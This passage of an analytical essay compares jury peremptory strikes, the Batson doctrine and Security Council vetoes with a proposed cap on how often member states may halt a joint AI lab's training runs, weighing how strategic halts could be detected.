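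The same method gives the cut-offs for slightly larger cases.

| Seats left | Prosecutor's strikes | Defence's strikes | Prosecutor strikes below | Defence strikes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.305 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.725 |

A prosecutor facing a juror with a 0.35 probability of voting to convict should strike if one seat is left and each side has one strike. If two seats are left and each side still has one strike, he should accept the juror, because he may need the strike for somebody worse. He should also accept if one seat is left but the defence has two strikes, since the defence would probably remove any good replacement.

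Real selections have too many combinations for a lawyer to work this out in court. Ford suggests a simpler rule. If each side has j strikes left and x seats are open, a lawyer should strike anyone who seems to be in the least favourable j/(2j + x) of the population. With ten strikes a side and 12 seats, that is the worst 31%. In the two cases above with one strike a side, the rule gives 0.333 and 0.25, compared with the prosecutor's exact cut-offs of 0.375 and 0.333. A lawyer who followed it would strike slightly too rarely, at least in these small examples.

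Strikes should produce no rush to use up the allowance at the end, even if halts would. In the four-review model, a member that still has a halt in October uses it on any danger at all. But a prosecutor with one strike and one seat left should still accept any juror above 0.5, because the replacement would be no better on average.

### Why it can help to decide first

If the two lawyers agree on how each juror is likely to vote, it doesn't matter who decides first, because they never both want to strike the same person. If they disagree, a juror can look bad to both. The lawyer who decides first can then accept the juror, knowing that the other will have to use a strike.

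Roth and colleagues calculate the advantage of deciding first when there is one seat to fill, each side has one strike, and the two lawyers' opinions are independent. Both lawyers dislike the first juror a quarter of the time. When that happens, a prosecutor who decides first has a 5/8 chance of conviction by his own estimate, compared with 1/2 if he decides second. The advantage of going first is therefore a quarter of 1/8, or about three percentage points.

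Their proof assumes that each side would rather see its opponent lose a strike than lose one itself. That is natural when the two sides want opposite verdicts, but it may fail for other preferences. DeGroot and Kadane (1980), in *Optimal Challenges for Selection*, extended the model to any set of items that two parties choose together, and to selection in groups or from a full list. They showed that going first is never a disadvantage in an important special case they call regular.

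The order of decisions would also matter in a joint lab when several members saw the same danger and each hoped that another would use up a halt. If they had to declare their decisions in a fixed order, the early speakers could decline, and the last would halt, knowing that nobody else had. The lab would stop in time, but the same member would use up a halt each time, so members would probably insist on taking turns to speak last.

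### What strikes do to juries

Lawyers who can't see the later jurors let through many people they would otherwise have removed. Moro and Van der Linden (2021), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, simulated 12-person juries with six strikes a side. With random selection, more than 70% of juries had at least one member from the tenth of the population least willing to convict. Selecting juror by juror reduced this to between 27% and 29%, depending on how divided opinion was, and striking from a full list reduced it to less than 1%.

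The difference arises partly because some lawyers run out of strikes and partly because others save them. Moro and Van der Linden note that a side with fewer strikes left than its opponent may accept a slightly extreme juror to save a strike for a very extreme one. This is sensible, and the designers of a veto budget would want members to save their vetoes for serious dangers in the same way.

Even the best possible rule for using a halt can miss the worst danger. In the four-review model, a member with one halt who followed this rule gained almost as much on average as if it had seen all the dangers in advance, but it stopped the worst danger of the year in only 64% of years. The average gain is high because, when the member misses the worst danger, the one it stops is usually almost as bad. If one danger were far worse than all the others, missing it would do much more harm.

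Choosing from a full list can also leave more juries without minority members. In simulations where 10% of the population belonged to a minority with very different views, 2.3% of juries chosen from a full list had at least one minority member, compared with 17.1% of those chosen juror by juror. The gap was much smaller when the two groups' views overlapped more.

Strikes also pull juries towards the majority view. Each side removes people at one end, so those near the median are the most likely to serve. In Ford's main model, the average person has a 55.6% chance of voting to convict, and heavy use of strikes raises the average among jurors by less than half a percentage point. In a population strongly inclined to convict, the average rises from 83.3% to 86.9%. Strikes have a much larger effect on variety. Members of a randomly chosen jury range from about 30% to 80% likely to convict, but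 with 24 strikes a side they are all between 52% and 60%. Schwartz and Schwartz (1996), in *The Challenge of Peremptory Challenges*, see this as an advantage, because a jury without extreme members can more easily reach the unanimous verdict that most courts require.

Removing extreme people does not prevent one-sided juries. Suppose each side has 12 strikes and the court needs 12 jurors, so the list has 36 names. In Ford's example, 27 of them would vote to convict and nine would vote to acquit. The prosecutor can strike all nine, and the jury is 12–0 for conviction. A random jury from the same list would split 9–3 on average. Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proves that both common procedures increase the chance of a jury drawn entirely from one end of the range of opinion, and that no procedure with strikes is certain to reduce it.

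These models assume that lawyers can tell how jurors will vote, but the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Ford describes a study by Zeisel and Diamond of 12 criminal trials in Chicago, which compared the votes of the real jurors with those of people the lawyers had struck and of others chosen at random. On a scale from −100 for the worst possible strikes to +100 for the best, prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defence lawyers +17. Scores in individual trials were much further from zero, and in two of the 12 the strikes seem to have greatly reduced the chance of a guilty verdict. In a study of 16 federal trials in New York, the two sides often struck the same person, which should rarely happen if both can judge jurors well.

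Lawyers who know little about individual jurors fall back on demographic categories. Revesz (2016), in *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge*, argues that this probably makes juries more conservative, because liberal jurors are easier to recognise by their demographic traits. A state deciding how to use a halt would know far more about the lab's work than a lawyer learns about jurors in a short questioning session, but it might still halt the kinds of work whose dangers were easiest to recognise and miss other dangerous work.

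### Evidence from court records

*Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (Diamond et al., 2009), a study of 277 civil trials, found that lawyers' strikes were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but the two sides' strikes offset each other, so the make-up of juries stayed about the same. *Race, Gender, and Juries* (Flanagan, 2018), however, found that prosecutors' strikes in North Carolina felony trials raised the conviction rate of Black men.

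The most direct test comes from Arizona, which abolished strikes from January 2022. Halper and Kashner compared convictions in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, with those in New Mexico, which kept strikes. After the change, the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants fell by about 13 percentage points in Maricopa County. The gap stayed the same in trials before a judge alone, which suggests that strikes were responsible. The estimate assumes that the relative strength of the two groups' cases going to trial did not change, and Halper and Kashner inferred ethnicity from surnames. Strikes can affect verdicts without changing a jury's racial make-up, because people of the same race differ in how ready they are to convict.

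Huey used records from a Mississippi court district to score members of the jury pool by how many of their answers under questioning favoured the prosecution or the defence. White people who ended up on juries leaned more towards the defence than White people in the pool did. In her model, this happens when prosecutors use their strikes on minority jurors, which leaves the defence free to strike the White people most inclined to convict.

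Because strikes are limited, a prosecutor who uses one on a minority juror has one fewer to use on anyone else. Similarly, a lab member who used a halt for selfish reasons would have one fewer left to stop a real danger later, so part of the harm would fall on everyone who was relying on that member.

### Do lawyers hold strikes back?

Lawyers leave many strikes unused. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) studied jury trials in a large Florida county from January 2015 to September 2017, excluding death-penalty cases. The defence used all its strikes, or all but one, in 54.7% of trials, and the prosecution did so in 38.4%. Otherwise, a side had at least two left.

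Unused strikes don't prove that lawyers hoard them. In the example with one seat and one strike a side, a prosecutor who plays perfectly finishes with an unused strike 44% of the time because the juror who takes the seat is acceptable. A lawyer might also have strikes left after saving them for a terrible juror who never appeared. In most court records the two cases look the same.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme compared Florida defendants whose lawyers had used every strike with those whose lawyers had one left. They treat which group a defendant falls into as luck, since a lawyer who runs out has probably drawn a less favourable pool. Defendants whose lawyers ran out were more likely to be convicted, and for Black defendants the difference was about 19 percentage points. If lawyers with one strike left had often seated hostile jurors to save it, their clients should have done about as badly. The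 result suggests that these lawyers usually didn't need the leftover strike, but it doesn't show what lawyers with several left were doing. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether lawyers keep strikes they should use.

### Replacement jurors and lost time

A strike is as decisive as a halt, and a lawyer usually doesn't have to explain it unless the other side alleges discrimination. But a court replaces a struck juror with someone from the pool and the trial goes ahead, so the lawyer's main risk is that the new juror will be worse. A lab can't recover the time it loses to a halt. When the halt ends, the members have the same model and a shorter lead over their competitors.

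Jury strikes also burden different people than lab halts would, mainly those who report for jury service and go home again. US courts summoned more than 37 million people in 2019 and seated fewer than 1.3 million, according to figures cited by Halper and Kashner, and uncertainty about strikes is one reason courts call so many. The opposing lawyer loses little time when a juror leaves, so courts can be generous with strikes. A halt would disrupt the other members of a lab far more.

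The greatest difference between jury strikes and lab halts is that opposing lawyers' strikes can offset each other. Neither lawyer is trying to seat an impartial jury. Salam (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy in Jury Selection*, gives an example in which a prosecutor does better by removing the juror who would judge the evidence more accurately. Courts accept such self-interest partly because the other lawyer's strikes push the opposite way, as they did in the civil trials where the two sides' strikes cancelled out. A lab member can't use a halt to offset another member's halt, so if two members each call one for selfish reasons, the lab stops for twice as long.

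## The Batson doctrine and strikes made for a hidden reason

Opposing lawyers' strikes cancel out only if each side has enough to remove the people it doesn't want. For much of the twentieth century, prosecutors in many parts of the US had more strikes than there were Black people in the jury pool, so the limit on strikes didn't stop them from removing every one. A Black defendant with the same number of strikes could not remove every White person. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court attributes many of the period's all-white juries to this imbalance.

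A veto budget could fail in the same way. A member with two halts and one strategic window a year could halt the lab in that window every year and still have a halt left. US courts eventually added a second safeguard, an inquiry into the lawyer's motive known as the Batson doctrine, after the 1986 case that began it.

### Strikes that no judge could question

In the 1960s a prosecutor in Talladega County, Alabama, struck all six Black people eligible to serve at the trial of Swain, a Black defendant. The all-white jury sentenced Swain to death. His lawyers showed that no Black person had sat on a jury in the county for more than a decade. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Swain v. Alabama* (1965).

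The justices reasoned that strikes would no longer be peremptory if each one could lead to a hearing on whether the lawyer had been reasonable and sincere. Judges therefore had to presume that the prosecutor wanted an impartial jury, even if the defence alleged that he had removed all the Black people because they were Black. A defendant could win only by showing that prosecutors had done this in case after case, whatever the crime and whoever the defendant, so that Black people never served on juries.

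Almost nobody could meet that standard. A defence lawyer would have had to find out the race of everyone in the pool, and which side had struck whom, over many past trials. In a later counterfeiting case, the trial judge cited Swain and rejected an objection to the striking of five of seven Black potential jurors, even though the prosecutor had said on the record that she used race as a criterion. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

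Governments negotiating a joint lab might well start from the Swain position, since few would want their partners to judge whether they were sincere about a danger. Members would then have to wait for a long record of another member's halts before they could accuse it of abusing them.

### Batson's three steps

In Batson v. Kentucky, the prosecutor had removed the Black people from the pool at a Black man's trial, and the judge had denied the objection without ruling on the request for a hearing. The Supreme Court in effect overruled Swain and let a defendant rely on the strikes in his own trial. It set out three steps:

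1. The defence presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, such as a high rate of strikes against Black jurors.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason for each strike that has nothing to do with race.
3. The defence can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether race was a substantial part of the real motive.

Lawyers still need not explain their strikes until the first step succeeds. Later rulings extended the procedure to civil cases, to strikes by defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

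The justices also rejected the argument that race-based strikes were fair because both sides could make them. They held that a single discriminatory strike violates the Constitution, whatever strikes the other side makes. They likewise rejected the defence that a prosecutor might reasonably expect a Black juror to favour a Black defendant. A prosecutor who acted on that belief might sincerely have been trying to win, but he was still using race. Similarly, a state might sincerely believe that a delay served its people and still be misusing a right to halt the lab that was meant for dangers.

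The second step is easy to satisfy. In Purkett v. Elem (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a juror because of his long, unkempt hair and his facial hair. The Supreme Court held that a reason given at the second step need not be persuasive or even plausible, as long as it isn't discriminatory. An implausible reason could still fail at the third step, but only if the judge concluded that the lawyer was lying about it.

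Prosecutors prepared reasons for their strikes in advance. Leshem's *Jury Selection as Election* (2019) describes a handout from a training course for North Carolina prosecutors that listed acceptable reasons for a strike, including "body language", "lack of eye contact" and "air of defiance". In some cases prosecutors read their reasons from a manual. A state could just as easily prepare its reasons for halting the lab.

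### Comparing the people struck with the people seated

Because lawyers can easily produce an explanation for a strike, courts came to rely on how the lawyer treated similar jurors. In Miller-El v. Dretke (2005), the Supreme Court held that if the reason for striking a Black juror applies equally well to a White juror whom the prosecutor accepted, this is evidence of discrimination. The two jurors need not be identical. The judge also has grounds for suspicion if a prosecutor claims to be worried about something but never asks jurors about it.

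The best-documented case involves Curtis Flowers, a Black man whom the same Mississippi prosecutor tried six times for the murder of four people in a furniture shop. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the jury selection trial by trial.

| Trial | Black jurors eligible | Prosecutor's strikes on Black jurors | Black jurors seated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 of 12 strikes | 0 | Convicted |
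| Second | 5 | 5, one disallowed | 1 | Convicted |
| Third | 16 | 15 of 15 strikes | 1 | Convicted |
| Fourth | 16 | 11 of 11 strikes | 5 | No verdict |
| Fifth | Unknown | Unknown | 3 | No verdict |
| Sixth | 6 | 5 of 6 strikes | 1 | Convicted |

Mississippi's highest court overturned the first two convictions for other misconduct and the third for discriminatory strikes. In the trials with records, the prosecutor struck or tried to strike 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck.

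In the third and fourth trials, the prosecutor ran out of strikes before he had removed every Black prospective juror. The four juries with at most one Black member all convicted Flowers, while the two with three or more could not agree. Six juries are too few to prove that the difference in membership caused the difference in verdicts. Still, a tight cap evidently reduced how much he could do, though it did not change his aim.

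Luck can't explain the counts. If the prosecutor had picked his 15 strikes at random from the 44 people available in the third trial, the chance of striking only Black people would have been about 1 in 14 billion. In the sixth trial, the chance that at least five of his six strikes would fall on Black people was about 1 in 1,900. But lawyers don't strike at random, and a criterion chosen without regard to race can still correlate with it. In a small town, for example, a prosecutor might strike everybody who knew the defendant's family.

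The comparison of jurors dealt with that possibility. The prosecutor said he had struck a Black woman, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. She had connections to 34 people in the case. He accepted three White people who had connections to 31, 27 and 18, and asked them no individual follow-up questions about those connections. He also said, wrongly, that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters. In total, he put 145 questions to the five Black people he struck and 12 questions to the 11 White people who served. The justices pointed out that a lawyer can find a usable excuse to strike anyone by asking enough questions, and can avoid finding one for a comparable White juror by asking none.

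The justices reversed the sixth conviction by seven votes to two, nine years after the trial, and declined to say whether any one of these facts alone would have been enough. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, called the case "likely one of a kind". Justice Thomas dissented, denying that the prosecutor had discriminated. According to The Federal Docket's *Flowers v. Mississippi*, he also called the Batson ruling a "misguided effort".

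### Pitchford, Clark and Manning

Seven years later, the Supreme Court again reviewed the same prosecutor's strikes. Terry Pitchford, who is Black, was convicted in 2006 over a robbery in which his accomplice killed a White shopkeeper. The same judge presided at his trial and Flowers's (Denning 2026, *Case Summary*). According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row*, the final pool had 36 White people and five Black people, and the prosecutor used seven strikes, four of them on Black people. He had written "W" or "B" beside the names on his list.

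The prosecutor's reasons were that one Black juror came back late from a break, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and the fourth resembled Pitchford in being young, unmarried and a father. The judge declared each reason neutral and moved on. When the defence raised the matter again, he said the objection was already on the record. Mississippi's highest court then ruled that Pitchford had given up the argument that the reasons were pretexts, because his lawyers hadn't made it at trial.

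In May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that ruling by five votes to four in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). The majority held that the trial judge had skipped the third step and that no reasonable court could have blamed the defence for it. They did not decide whether the strikes, made twenty years earlier, were discriminatory, and they sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Gorsuch, for the dissenters, stressed that federal courts may overturn state rulings only in narrow circumstances, and that one of Pitchford's lawyers had later said she failed to challenge the reasons as pretexts.

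In June 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal of Tony Clark, another Black defendant sentenced to death in Mississippi. Sotomayor (2026), in *Clark v. Mississippi*, agreed because of how his lawyers had framed the appeal, but criticised the state court. The prosecution had struck Black jury candidates at more than five times the rate of White ones. It had also investigated some of the best-qualified Black candidates but not similar White ones. Mississippi's court had upheld the strikes partly because Clark's trial lawyer had not compared struck and seated jurors. When Clark then complained about the lawyer, the court appeared to require him to show that a successful objection would have changed the verdict. Sotomayor called that "almost certainly wrong", since a defendant could meet the test only by arguing that jurors' race affects how they vote, an assumption Batson forbids.

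Another Mississippi case is pending. In September 2026 the ACLU of Mississippi, a civil liberties group, and its partners asked the state's highest court to consider the jury selection at Willie Manning's 1994 trial. Prosecutors struck six of the nine Black candidates. According to the group, one reason was that a candidate read *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines with a mainly Black readership.

### How often objections succeed

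Leshem cites a survey by Kenneth Melilli of every published federal and state decision in the seven years after Batson. Of 1,156 objections, 191 (16.5%) succeeded. In many jurisdictions, far more objections passed the first step than survived the third. A later study of federal cases from 2000 to 2009 found that judges almost always accepted the striking lawyer's neutral reason, both at trial and on appeal. In the thirty years after Batson, North Carolina's highest court never upheld an objection to strikes against minority jurors.

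These samples come from published decisions, which leave out many trials. If a trial judge disallows a strike on the spot, as in Flowers's second trial, the ruling may never be published. Some of the failed objections also deserved to fail. So the survey doesn't show that five out of six discriminatory strikes were allowed.

Strike records provide some of the missing evidence. In North Carolina felony trials, prosecutors struck 20.6% of Black jurors and 9.7% of White ones, while defence lawyers struck 9.9% of Black jurors and 22.2% of White ones. In the state's death-penalty trials between 1990 and 2010, prosecutors struck Black jurors 2.5 times as often as others. Some of the difference may reflect innocent criteria that happen to correlate with race, but it is too large and too consistent to be compatible with a record of no violations.

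A bias of this size would seldom show in a single trial. Suppose a pool has five Black candidates and the prosecutor strikes each with a probability of 20.6%. In 72% of trials he will strike at most one, too few to show a pattern. An unbiased prosecutor who struck each with a probability of 9.7% would strike at most one in 92% of trials. The difference is obvious over hundreds of trials, but a judge has to rule on the strikes in just one.

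*An Uneven Scale* (Cole, 2025) reports another explanation, that lawyers dislike accusing a colleague of racism and judges dislike finding a lawyer guilty of it. Delegates to a joint lab would be just as reluctant to accuse each other of bad faith, and such an accusation might also cause a diplomatic incident.

### Dropping the need to prove intent

Some courts and legislatures have responded by no longer requiring proof that the lawyer meant to discriminate. Washington State's General Rule 37, which its highest court adopted in 2018, tells judges to disallow a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The rule treats several common excuses as presumptively invalid, including that a juror distrusts the police or lives in a high-crime neighbourhood. If the lawyer cites a juror's demeanour, the judge or the opposing lawyer must have noticed it too, which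 rules out most of the excuses in the North Carolina handout. California's AB 3070, which applied to criminal trials from 2022, similarly asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would see race or another protected trait as a factor. The law defines "substantial likelihood" as more than a mere possibility but less than more likely than not.

These rules do little harm when a judge wrongly disallows a strike. A juror who should have been struck serves, but that juror has already passed the challenges for cause. Judging halts by appearances would be riskier. It could let a dangerous run continue just because the member objecting to it also stood to benefit from the halt.

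Other jurisdictions have abolished strikes. England did so in 1988. The common law had given defendants 35, a statute of 1530 cut that to 20 for most crimes, and by 1965 the limit was seven strikes, which lawyers rarely used. Canada abolished strikes in 2019, after a jury acquitted a White farmer of killing Colten Boushie, a young Indigenous man. The defence had struck people who appeared to be Indigenous. Arizona abolished strikes in 2022, and Halper and Kashner found that this narrowed the conviction gap between Hispanic and other defendants.

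Abolishing strikes can also move the abuse elsewhere. In medieval England, the Crown's prosecutors could remove any number of jurors without giving a reason until a statute of 1305 required one. Judges then interpreted the statute to let prosecutors tell any juror to "stand aside" and give a reason only if too few people were left to fill the jury. According to Cole, this in effect gave prosecutors an almost unlimited number of strikes. When England abolished the defence's strikes in 1988, it let prosecutors keep a version of this power.

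In the US, the most likely substitute for peremptory strikes is the challenge for cause, which has no numerical limit. In the Supreme Court's three most recent Batson cases before Pitchford, including Flowers, challenges for cause had removed most of the Black candidates before the lawyers used any peremptory strikes. Cole therefore doubts that strengthening Batson would change juries much. Similarly, if a lab capped halts but let members request unlimited extra safety tests, members might cause the same delays by requesting tests.

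### The case for unexplained strikes

Defenders of strikes can admit that lawyers abuse them. Their oldest argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed in Swain, is that some bias is real but can't be proved. A lawyer may sense hostility in a juror's look or tone and have no evidence to show a judge. Strikes also let the lawyer question jurors bluntly to find grounds for a challenge for cause, because he can remove anyone he has offended. And both sides are more likely to accept a verdict from jurors they had a chance to reject.

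In a newer defence, Leshem argues that a defendant doesn't choose to be in court, so the court's power over him is more legitimate if he has some say in who judges him. On this view, he shouldn't have to justify his strikes, just as voters don't have to justify their choices. The argument also explains why courts allow more strikes when the possible punishment is worse. But it doesn't justify strikes by the prosecutor, who acts for the state and isn't subject to the court's power in the same way. Leshem would take strikes away from the prosecution or, failing that, give it fewer and make it explain them.

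Both arguments have counterparts for a joint lab. A member's experts may distrust a model before they can demonstrate a fault, and a halt that required proof would come too late. If the halt right is meant to protect states that the majority can outvote, the small founders resemble the defendant, and the US, which holds a majority of the votes, resembles the prosecutor. On Leshem's reasoning, the small founders would then have the better claim to halt the lab without explanation.

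### What a pattern of halts could prove

Statistical evidence is useful under Batson because lawyers have many strikes and the pool contains relatively few people of the race in question. In Pitchford's trial, seven strikes chosen at random from 41 people would have removed at least four of the five Black candidates about once in 620 draws. Each member of a lab would have only two or three halts a year, so its partners could learn much less from how it used them.

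Suppose a quarter of the lab's review points fall in a given member's strategic windows, and an honest member is equally likely to halt at any review. The probability that all of an honest member's halts land in its windows is 1/4 for one halt, 1/16 for two and 1/64 for three. A tighter cap on halts therefore makes it harder to show from a year's record that a member is halting for strategic reasons.

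How suspicious the partners should be also depends on what they thought at the start. Suppose they initially see a one in five chance that the member uses its halts for advantage, and that a member doing so always halts in a window. The third column below gives the probability they should assign to that motive after each halt in a window.

| Halts, all in windows | Chance if the member is honest | Probability that it seeks advantage | Chance if honest and half of all dangers fall in windows | Probability that it seeks advantage |
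|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/4 | 50% | 1/2 | 33% |
| Two | 1/16 | 80% | 1/4 | 50% |
| Three | 1/64 | 94% | 1/8 | 67% |

The last two columns no longer assume that dangers are spread evenly. A member's experts are likely to worry most about the largest training run, and delaying that run would also help a rival most. If half of all dangers fall in strategic windows, there is a one in three chance that the member was honest even after three suspicious halts.

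A cap may strengthen this overlap. As in the four-review model, members with few halts should let moderate dangers pass and save their halts for the worst ones. If the worst dangers arise in the most important runs, honest members will concentrate their halts on the same runs as dishonest members.

Coincidences also become more likely as the number of members grows. If all nine founders are honest and have one halt each, and dangers are spread evenly, the chance that at least one founder's halt lands in its window is 92%. The chance that some founder has all of its halts in its windows is 44% with two halts each and 13% with three. Partners who looked for suspicious records and accused whoever had one would often accuse an honest founder.

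If they waited for more evidence, they would need three halts in windows to reach odds of 1 in 64, whatever the cap. At fourteen days each, those halts would stop work for 42 days. A cap of one halt a year would spread them over three years, and a member with two halts a year would need more than twenty years to match the 41 strikes in Flowers. The Swain rule was weak because it also required a long history.

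A member with three halts could hide its motive even more easily by using one of them outside its windows. In the Supreme Court's view, the prosecutor in Flowers's sixth trial may have accepted one Black juror to disguise the pattern in a similar way. An honest member would have at least two of three halts in windows 16% of the time, ten times as often as it would have all three there. A member with mixed motives wouldn't need a disguise. If half its halts landed in windows, its typical record after four halts would be two inside and two outside, which should raise its partners' suspicion only from 20% to 31%.

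The other kind of evidence is the comparison of similar cases. If a member halted one run over a flaw and let a similar run with the same flaw go ahead, its partners could ask why. With unlimited halts, it would struggle to answer. With a cap, it could say that it had been saving its halt, and that might well be true. In the four-review model, a member with one halt should let a danger of 0.65 pass in January and halt over a danger of 0.55 in July. A prosecutor short of strikes can give the same excuse, but he makes all his choices within a few hours, from people the judge can also see. A lab member makes its choices months apart, and nobody else can check how much it expected to need the halt later.

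## Limits on unilateral action in the Security Council and trade law

A limit on how often a state may act alone works only if the state accepts it and goes on accepting it, because no judge has the kind of authority over sovereign states that a trial judge has over a lawyer's strikes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council never accepted such a limit, and each can veto the Council's decisions as often as it likes. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted a limit on safeguards, which are temporary import barriers. After using a safeguard, a member must wait before imposing another on the same product.

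### Eighty years of unlimited vetoes

The UN Security Council has 15 members, and a decision needs nine votes in favour. China, France, Russia, the UK and the US can each block any draft that isn't purely procedural by voting against it. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every council member could block action, which often paralysed the council. The UN's founders responded by limiting who held the veto, but not how often holders could use it.

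The Security Council's five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments by the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026).

| Member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | 96 during the Cold War, but none from March 1984 to April 1994 |
| US | 94 | First in 1970, most often on behalf of Israel |
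| UK | 30 | None since December 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, every one alongside Russia |
| France | 18 | None since December 1989 |

The members' figures add up to 318, because the records of two private meetings do not name the state that cast the veto.

Between 1990 and 2014 the permanent members vetoed 30 draft resolutions, just over one a year. Between 2015 and 2024 they vetoed 37, nearly four a year. They blocked seven of those in 2024, the most in any year since 1986, with Russia casting four vetoes, the US three and China one. In 2025 the US and Russia cast two each. The veto power did not change over this period, so the swings must come from politics. France and the UK have gone decades without using the veto, although their right to it is also unlimited.

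In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, although 11 members supported it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). On 30 October Russia vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). A Russian draft to extend the UN's peacekeeping mission there then won only three votes, and the 35-year-old mission lost its mandate the next day. When an activity needs regular renewal, a single veto can therefore end it for good, which makes a veto much more powerful than a halt that expires after a fixed time.

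Some vetoes had little to do with the decision at hand. *Security Council Reform* (Wouters and Ruys, 2005) describes how China vetoed UN observers for Guatemala in 1997 and the renewal of a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia in 1999 because both countries had relations with Taiwan. In 1955 the government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia's application to join the UN, and the Soviet Union vetoed Japan's in retaliation. Members of a joint lab could likewise call a halt to punish a partner over something unrelated or to retaliate for another halt.

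### Threats that leave no record

A permanent member often gets its way without voting, because sponsors may weaken or drop a draft that it threatens to veto. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto, and it doesn't appear in counts of vetoes. States usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass, so most threats leave no written record. Security Council Report suggests that a think tank could keep a log of threats, but the think tank would often have to decide whether to believe a diplomat who says they heard a threat or one who denies making it.

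Veto threats may have done more harm than vetoes cast. According to Wouters and Ruys, France and the US blocked a strong intervention force without casting a veto during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which about 800,000 people died. Ten years later, Russia and China threatened vetoes to hold off UN intervention in Darfur, where both had commercial interests.

A veto budget would count a member's halts but not its threats. A member with one halt left could threaten to use it at every review of the year, and would lose it only if its partners refused to give way. The cap would still weaken some threats. In the four-review model, a member with one halt in January should save it unless the danger exceeds 0.695, so its partners could safely ignore a threat over something that mattered to it much less. But they would have to guess how much it cared, and if they guessed too low, it would halt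 the lab.

### Pledges, debates and a neglected rule

France suggested in 2001 that the Security Council's permanent members voluntarily restrain their use of the veto. In *Should the UN Security Council veto be limited?*, Evans (2015) notes that most people at first dismiss the idea, and recalls an Australian prime minister's complaint that gentlemen's agreements fail because there are too few gentlemen. World leaders left veto restraint out of their declaration on mass atrocities at the 2005 UN summit, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the US.

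Two pledges followed in 2015. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree to suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. So far 107 states have backed the proposal, but France is the only permanent member among them. A code of conduct from a group of smaller states asks every Council member, permanent or elected, not to vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The UK made the word "credible" a condition of its support, perhaps because it feared drafts with a hidden political purpose. The code has the support of 130 member states, including France and the UK. Neither country had cast a veto for 25 years, so the pledges mostly bound permanent members that were already not using it.

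In April 2022 the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, decided to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter, unless it was already doing so in an emergency session. The vetoing state may speak first. It need not explain its veto, but every state that has cast one since then has chosen to speak. The Assembly had held 13 such debates by the end of 2025. After the Iran vetoes of 17 September 2026, it met on 1 October, the last day the rule allowed (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

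The US, the UK and France co-sponsored the rule. Russia had just invaded Ukraine and vetoed a draft resolution about it, so the debates were likely to embarrass Russia first. Many US vetoes concern Israel, which the Assembly already discusses in emergency session. Vetoes peaked in 2024, two years after the rule took effect. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza would have raised the count anyway, so the peak doesn't prove the debates useless. But having to answer for a veto in public evidently did not deter states with a strong interest at stake.

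To keep members from judging their own cases, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter also requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, though not from decisions on coercive measures such as sanctions. States followed the rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and compliance since 1960 has been extremely rare. States avoided the rule by calling a dispute a "situation" or by arguing that a draft resolution fell under the Charter's chapter on coercion. In 1976, France vetoed a draft on its dispute with the Comoros over the island of Mayotte, and its representative defended the vote by citing earlier members who had done the same without challenge.

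In March 2026 Liechtenstein and a group of other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution to revive the rule on abstention by parties to a dispute. Liechtenstein told a session of the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation* that a state would count as a party if it had threatened or used force in violation of the Charter or had a competing territorial claim. The African states replied that the text was already clear and that members needed to obey it. Such a resolution could not force a permanent member to abstain.

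A joint lab could adopt a similar rule and bar members from halting work when they stand to gain from the delay. Experience with Article 27(3) suggests that members would argue over who stood to gain, and that each unpunished breach would set a precedent for the next. A limit on the number of halts is easier to police because members can simply count them.

### Why no government has proposed a number

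Governments have suggested many other limits on the veto. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group on the Question of Equitable Representation* (2000) lists 48 proposals and positions, from keeping the veto unchanged to abolishing it. None would cap the number of vetoes in a period. The closest proposals would require two permanent members to veto a draft together, let the Assembly confirm vetoes by a two-thirds vote, or set an end date for the veto, possibly around 2030. Wouters and Ruys's survey of national positions contains no cap either. In 2026 the chairs of the Assembly's negotiations asked about written justifications, agreement across regional groups and a higher threshold for a veto, but not about a quota.

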